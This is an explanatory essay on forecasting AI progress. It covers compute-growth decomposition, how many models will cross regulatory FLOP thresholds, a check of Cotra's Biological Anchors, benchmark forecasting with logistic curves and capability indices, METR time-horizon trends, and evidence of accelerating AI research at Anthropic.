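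Splitting compute growth into parts lets a forecaster change one and leave the others alone. Training time is the obvious one to change. Epoch AI found that it has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. On the current trend, training runs will reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, annual growth in compute will fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold. This forecast is conditional, since developers might respond by using more chips, but extrapolating total compute alone would not reveal the limit on training time.

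Armstrong and colleagues tested when such splitting improves forecasts, using data on British road deaths, injuries and accidents. Their rule is to split a series only if each part can be forecast as well as the whole. Compared with forecasting the total directly, splitting reduced error by 16% in the 150 forecasts that met this condition and increased it by 42% in the 75 that did not. On a simple average, splitting every time would have increased error by about 3%.

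Because errors multiply, two parts that are each 20% too high make the total 44% too high. Suppose each of four parts could be off by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by a factor of about 1.7, because some of them cancel out. If all four are wrong in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2.9. Some errors in forecasts of AI computing power should offset each other, since a rush of spending can drive up chip prices and so reduce the operations each dollar buys. But an investment slump could reduce both the number of chips and the length of training runs.

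### How many models will cross a legal threshold?

Regulators also need to forecast how many models will exceed their compute thresholds. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, built their forecast in these steps:

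1. Project the world's total AI compute. One source implied growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1.
2. Assign 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Set the largest model's share of that training compute at between 5% and 50%, as in past years.
4. Divide the rest among smaller models in the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total.
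5. Draw models at random until the compute for each size class runs out, then count those above the threshold.

The median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively.

The number of models above the threshold rises quickly because the threshold is fixed. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today will be 1/125 the size of the largest run in three years. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run to date, which would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year.

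Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses six inputs, including investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models a year and how many of them come close to the frontier. Its median forecast is 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2030, its conservative scenario gives 61 models and its aggressive scenario gives 528. The team also reports using judgment. It lowered the investment figures when the first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, and it compared two of the inputs with the guesses of 13 colleagues.

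If the count grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's 2027 and 2030 figures, it would reach almost 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

The forecast of ten models by 2026 can now be checked, and the forecast of 30 can be checked next month. The count needed to check them is itself partly an estimate, because Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark performance when the developer reports no details. A model near the threshold could therefore be above or below it.

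### Biological Anchors, checked five years later

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra applied the same kind of decomposition to the much bigger question of when AI would match human abilities in general. Cotra's Biological Anchors report first estimated the compute needed to train such a system, using a weighted average of five guesses, some based on the computing capacity of the human brain. It then projected spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress (the fall in compute needed for a given result) to find when a developer could afford the training run. The forecast centered on the 2050s.

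Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors report using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and falling prices were close to what happened, which is impressive for a report that came out before the data center boom. She left out the growth in training time. Her big error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Crox's figures.

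Cotra's written reasoning shows how this happened. The main source, a study of six image-recognition models, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate, arguing that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on general ability. The adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where developers had already made most of the easy gains. Cotra had also said that this input got the least research.

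An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes a forecast far more if spending on compute stops growing. Suppose human-level AI needs ten billion times GPT-3's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the figure in Crox's comparison, the wait is 15 years with algorithmic progress of 30% a year and 10 years with progress of 200%. If spending stops growing, compute rises only with chip performance per dollar, at 1.49-fold a year, and the waits are 35 and 15 years.

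The 2050s date has not been tested, though Astral Codex Ten considers it no longer plausible and Cotra had moved the date to 2040 by 2022. The model's inputs could be tested. A reader who disagreed with its assumption about algorithms in 2020 could have changed that one number and kept the rest of the model, and would have been right to do so.

### Money, power and chips

Epoch AI offered its fourfold-to-fivefold rule as a starting point, to be adjusted for bottlenecks. Electricity probably won't be the first bottleneck to limit growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030 if current growth continues, and it expects supply to support runs of around 10. It also judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030. The main uncertainty it identifies is whether investment will keep up.

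Leading developers can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% in five years. The world's supply may now be growing more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total settles at 2.5-fold growth and the two companies keep growing at the same pace, they would reach 80% in three years.

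After that they could grow no faster than the world's supply does now, unless supply growth sped up. With chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the industry would have to spend about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Only an economy that AI had already transformed could afford this. Carey made the same kind of argument in 2018, but the limit is now much closer to current spending.

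The growth of AI computing power already shows signs of strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described a chip shortage that was forcing AI companies to choose between options such as raising prices, limiting customers' use and training smaller models. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that Anthropic's expansion made financing unlikely to be an immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing fourfold a year.

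Spending is easy to forecast over a few months. In February, Epoch AI projected capital spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the actual figure as $156.1 billion. A no-change forecast, which repeats the previous quarter's $140.6 billion, would have been 10% too low. This short-term accuracy is little evidence that spending in 2029 can be forecast as well, because companies have not yet placed the orders for that year.

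Construction plans let forecasters look further ahead, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, so the trend implies about 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Unless someone is building a larger site, the record will soon grow more slowly, though developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

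### From slower compute to slower capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown in compute would do to the length of tasks AI can complete. They assume that a model's time horizon, *Y*, depends on its training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, *A*. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*:

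- *Y* = F(*A* × *C*)
- growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of *A* is constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow at the same rate, so algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute *C* and experimental compute *E* both grow at rate *g*, then *A* × *C* grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*.

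From 2019 to 2025 both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if each 1% increase in *A* × *C* always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, ε. The result is a simple rule:

growth rate of *Y* = ε(1 + λ/β)*g*

If compute goes from quadrupling to doubling each year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons becomes 14 months.

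Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, the slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

They checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope linking the logarithms of compute and horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened a little among the largest models. If that flattening is real, additional compute extends the horizon by less and less, and the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

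The most debatable assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research and improve algorithms quickly without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could change it a great deal, because their number need not follow the size of a company's staff. The model also implies that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, but the data leave this estimate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

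Recent time horizons also fit the rule poorly. If their doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, the growth of training compute should have sped up too, but Epoch AI still describes that growth since 2020 with a single rate. Part of the gain would then come from something other than the amount of compute, and a compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to do long tasks by less than the model predicts.

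## Can benchmark scores be forecast by rule?

A forecaster can extend a trend in training compute without reaching a limit built into the measure, but a benchmark score cannot pass 100%. The score usually approaches that limit along an S-shaped path. It stays near zero while models fail almost every question, climbs steeply once they can solve typical ones, and flattens when only the hardest or faulty ones are left. Progress during either flat stretch barely changes the score, and the score cannot keep rising as fast as it does during the steep stretch.

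### Straight lines and S-curves

The standard rule for such data is to fit a logistic function:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *s* is the score as a fraction of 1, *t* is time in years, *t*₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets the steepness. The odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), are the ratio of solved questions to unsolved ones. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor, e^*k*, every year, so their logarithm follows a straight line, which an analyst can extrapolate like the logarithm of compute.

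Suppose the best score on a test was 30% in year one, 50% in year two and 70% in year three.

| Year | Best score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | ? | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | ? | 110% | 93% |

Both rules fit the first three years perfectly, so the past scores give no reason to prefer either. Their forecasts for year four differ by 6 points, and the straight line's forecast for year five is an impossible score.

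When scores are near zero, a straight-line forecast is more likely to be too low. If the best score rises from 2% to 5% in a year, the line gives 14% three years later and the logistic curve gives 47%. But at this stage, small differences in the early scores change the logistic forecast greatly. If the first score had been 1% instead of 2%, a difference of one answer on a 100-question test, the logistic forecast would have been 88%.

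The analyst also has to choose the curve's lower and upper limits. Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the true upper limit is 90%, a curve that approaches 100% will eventually be too high.

### Predicting from dates, compute or other tests

The simplest procedure uses the logistic curve to predict scores directly from models' release dates or the logarithm of their training compute. David Owen tested compute as a predictor in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using BIG-Bench, a large and varied set of tasks. He adjusted the compute figures for models that developers had kept small and trained on extra data to make them cheaper to run. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*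 that, in Owen's study, compute predicted the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. This makes sense if models master different tasks at different scales, because a sudden jump on one task then hardly changes the average.

Another procedure predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto called such relationships observational scaling laws because they come from existing models and require no new training runs. From a table of models' benchmark scores, the researchers computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about 80% of the variation. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so an analyst can estimate its score on a benchmark it has not been tested on.

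That is useful for an existing model but is little help in forecasting next year's. Ruan and colleagues could also predict scores from compute within a family of models that share a design. Pimpale and colleagues point out that this leaves out algorithmic improvements between families, so it would underestimate future scores.

The two-step procedure first projects a general measure of capability to a future date with a straight line, then uses a logistic curve to convert the projected capability into a benchmark score. The general measure can use data from many more models than have been tested on the benchmark, and it may keep rising steadily while the benchmark score is flat.

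### A backtest of six rules

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of these procedures on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Each version started from either release date or compute and predicted the benchmark score directly or through one of two general measures. These measures were the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers and, as in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

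The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each rule to the earliest group and forecast the next, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, for frontier models.

| General measure used | Error from compute (points) | Error from release date (points) |
|---|---|---|
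| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used a model's release date to predict the principal component, then used that to predict the score. Going through Elo ratings instead came second. Release date may do well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. It is also easier to obtain than compute, which few frontier developers now publish.

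These results are less decisive than they may look in the table. Few models were at the frontier in each group, and some test periods lasted only two months. The six rules also didn't include a no-change forecast, so the comparison doesn't show how much the best rule improved on repeating the latest record.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues applied the Elo version to three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems, Cybench contains cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench contains machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The researchers used Elo ratings because almost every public frontier model had one, although the principal component was slightly more accurate.

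They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort people put into getting the best performance from a model. For low elicitation, they gave each model the same simple setup with two command shells and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had tuned prompts and tools to the benchmark.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Target score | Date for target, low | Date for target, high |
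|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 | December 2026 | none |

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was roughly right but somewhat too optimistic. *The November Revolution*, an account of AI releases in November 2025, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 77.4%. Extrapolating back from the forecast's values of 87% for January and 90% for March gives about 84% for mid-November, about 7 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, the best public setup using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2%. Predicting no change from that score would have given an error of 15 points, about twice as large.

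This is one model's score, some weeks before the target date, and another model could have done better by January. The score fell below the forecast, even though Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from reasoning models. One possible explanation is that the assumed ceiling of 100% is too high, as it would be if some of the problems are faulty. Another is that the public results came from many different setups, so part of the past rise reflected better tuning, which may have slowed.

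The RE-Bench forecast is much harder to prove wrong. Its central date for AI to match the experts was December 2026, but its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which covers almost any plausible outcome.

### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

An Elo rating depends on which models are in the pool and on what users like. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a general measure from benchmark scores instead, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its capability index. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

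score = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the questions are similar in difficulty, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability.

We can work out these numbers from overlapping results, but not from a single score. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model C took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 2, model C's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units harder, and model B is two units more capable than model A, although they never took the same test.

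Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks at once. They used a computer to find the values whose predictions came closest to 1,324 known scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. Each model had to have results on at least four benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, so they set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of a unit.

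The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in the steady rise over time. The trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks either. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median trend was 0.54 units a year.

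An analyst can use this trend to forecast scores on any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known. If the best model scores 50% today, another year of progress raises its score to σ(0.55α), where α is the slope. That is 75% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and 90% on one with a slope of 4, so the same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts.

### Could the index have predicted the speedup?

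Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast from September 2024. They deliberately chose the least favorable date, because reasoning models arrived that month and set every later record in their data. They found that a straight line would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

The size of the forecast error depends on where the trend line starts. In their figures, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 in June 2024, a rise of only 0.17 a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given a forecast of about 2.0 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The forecast would have been too low by more than a year of progress at the average rate.

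If a rule can't predict such a change, it might at least detect one quickly. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the artificial histories that had none, so a detection justifies a closer look but is weak evidence by itself. In the real data, the method located a change in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

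In a more demanding test, Epoch AI later fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and scored each mainly on data from the six months after the fitting period. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the index, on time horizons and on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test did not determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

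The two lines describe what happened well, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have used them. Forecasters first have to recognize that a new kind of model has arrived and then wait for enough results to measure its trend.

### The current trend

The published index uses a different scale from the original study, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's latest trend, 14 points a year, is based on 13 record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026. Epoch AI also published the trend's projected values with 90% intervals, so anyone can check them.

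The trend line was more accurate than a no-change forecast in its first check. The last record in the fitted data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 on June 9. No model released over the next two months beat it, and by mid-August the trend line was 2 points above the record, which a forecaster could have taken for a slowdown. In mid-September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to *Alexander Barry*, the Epoch AI staff page of the researcher who leads work on the index. The trend line's value for that week was 165.8, with an interval of 162.5 to 171.5, while the no-change forecast was 3.5 points too low.

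Part of that close match may be luck. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own scores stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161 in the September 1 data to 162 two weeks later. If GPT-6 Astra's figure rose by a similar amount, the forecast missed by about a point. That error is still well inside the interval, but this is only one outcome, three months after the last data point used to fit the line.

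For December 31, 2026, the line gives 169.9, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.3. Epoch AI switched to a new statistical method for the index in November, so a fair check will need either the year-end result on the old scale or a conversion between the old and new scales.

The index can help forecast scores on a single benchmark, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5, at 150 on the index, scored below 10%, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A logistic curve through 10% at 150 and 88% at 162.5 gives 67% for GPT-5.5, which is at 158.7 and scored about 75%. For GPT-6 Astra, at 166, the curve gives 96%, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98%.

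This example makes the method look slightly better than it is. The index is based partly on FrontierMath results, and any reasonable curve that has reached 88% will soon predict a score in the nineties. The older score may also predate an audit that, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, raised scores across the board. A forecaster with only Claude Opus 4.5's score could not have worked out the curve's slope.

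### What a forecast score leaves open

A forecast such as "87% on SWE-bench Verified" is incomplete without a description of the test setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues used, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. The 29-point gap came from the tools, prompts and computation around the model. In their forecasts, this difference in setup moved the date for reaching 90% by almost two years.

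Scores also depend on the budget for each run. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A developer who pays for ten attempts and picks the best may get a much higher score from the same model. Since reasoning models arrived, using more compute at test time has become one of the main ways to raise scores, so a trend in record scores reflects both better models and bigger budgets. To separate the two, a forecaster could set a cost limit per task in advance and count only results within it.

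Scores can also rise because a model has seen the questions or answers in training (contamination) or because its developer has trained it for that type of test. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing benchmarks that developers report with ones they ignore. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their check can't exclude contamination, because questions from unreported benchmarks may still end up in training data.

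A single capability score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between subjects. GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September with 166, but it scored 164 on software engineering benchmarks, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. That three-point gap is about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. A coding benchmark forecast based on the general index can be off by that much even if the index forecast is exactly right.

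The hardest scores to forecast are those on benchmarks that nobody has written yet. GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4 and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another recent test, so there is little left to forecast on either. The difficulties and slopes of their replacements are unknown. Even after a new test comes out, its first results are usually too close to zero to help much in estimating its difficulty or slope. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, its forecasts for new tests will tend to be too low until some model starts solving a fair share of the questions.

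## Is growth in AI task length steady, slowing or speeding up?

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so the forecaster has to choose between steady exponential growth, an S-curve that levels off, and faster-than-exponential growth. Researchers have fitted all three to METR's horizons, and some of the fits have already been tested against later AI models.

### How METR computes a horizon

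METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, and relies on estimates where it has no good timings. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is 50%, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

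The average slope in the original data was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be a fifth of its 50% horizon, the same ratio that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports for models in general.

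The curve describes an average over tasks that differ a lot. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human completion times leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes their doubling time.

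### The doubling time depends on where the line starts

The original paper estimated that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exploratory analysis that excluded the shortest tasks showed growth about 20% faster from 2023 on. In January 2026 METR tested 14 models on a revised set of tasks, version 1.1, and published doubling times for different starting dates.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
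|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for 2019 is the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. METR describes 196 days as seven months.

On both sets of tasks, growth looks faster the later the trend line starts. From 2023 on, it also looks faster on the new tasks (2.8 doublings a year) than on the old ones (2.2). The long trend is 1.9, so more than half of the speed-up in that window appeared only with the new tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its later end. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

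In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks, so models could cross that range with little real improvement. This may explain some of the burst in 2024. The record crossed nearly all of the range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60. But growth stayed fast beyond that range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 3.7 months.

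For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the rate since 2023, but METR's original headline figure was seven months.

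The update also includes a warning that an exponential fitted to tasks a computer can check may not describe growth in abilities that depend on judgment. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment, and when METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

### The S-curve of early 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which it adds less each month, was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published in February 2026.

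A logistic curve stops accelerating when it reaches half its final height. The best models released around that June had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes on the tasks Ge and colleagues used, so their curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

The S-curve fitted the 15 horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison was bound to favor the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to raw minutes and scored both curves in raw minutes, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. They acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. Using raw minutes gives early models very little weight. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would miss by only about five minutes.

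Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason, each with its own S-curve. The base ability reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out. The reasoning ability was expected to reach its own in June 2026. The product can look exponential for years, as successive innovations in computer chips did. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

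They describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, rather than to replace them. They are right that the forecasts are fragile. METR's exponential had an R² of 0.98, but several other curves also fit the past data closely.

### Why the data can't fix the ceiling

Let *x* be the horizon that pure exponential growth would give, and let *M* be a ceiling. A logistic curve that starts out along the same path is:

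*H* = *x*/(1 + *x*/*M*)

While *x* is small compared with *M*, the denominator is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect. The table assumes that the exponential is at five hours today and doubles every four months.

| | 9 months ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.0 hour | 5.0 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Ceiling of 200 hours | 1.0 hour | 4.9 hours | 33 hours | 123 hours |
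| Ceiling of 20 hours | 1.0 hour | 4.0 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours |

To detect the lower ceiling today, a forecaster would have to tell a four-hour horizon from a five-hour one. METR's measurements are too imprecise for that, because its interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the longest horizon it had measured as of January 2026, ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. The curves that give four and five hours today differ by a factor of 17 two years later.

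A few months of new results can therefore settle questions that better curve fitting cannot. The single S-curve failed this test almost at once. In December 2025, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks that Ge and colleagues used, but they did not include it. That estimate was well above the curve's implied ceiling, although the lower end of its interval, 110 minutes, was not. GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours, judging by Lee's comparison with its successor, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours.

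The later figures come from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about five hours, still slightly below the 5.3-hour lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

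Astral Codex Ten lists the paper first among plateaus announced too early, ahead of solar power forecasts that repeatedly predicted an end to growth. It accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that a forecaster who expects the end soon should explain what will cause it or fall back on a default such as Lindy's law. For an AI trend that began in 2019, Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

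The two-part model has fared better, mainly because it has been tested less. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. By then the longest horizons were at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so they could hardly show a slowdown. Epoch AI's capability index shows no slowdown up to September, when GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on the trend line. But a curve that has only just passed its turning point would still be rising quickly, so three months of normal growth are weak evidence against the model.

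### The case for acceleration

The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's examination of Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

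The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the models behind that figure are unreleased, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. An earlier calculation without the newest internal models gave 1.7.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' account of METR's report, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but don't explain why it has lasted. METR gave little weight to polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people answered with little thought and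 individual gains don't translate into equal gains for the company.

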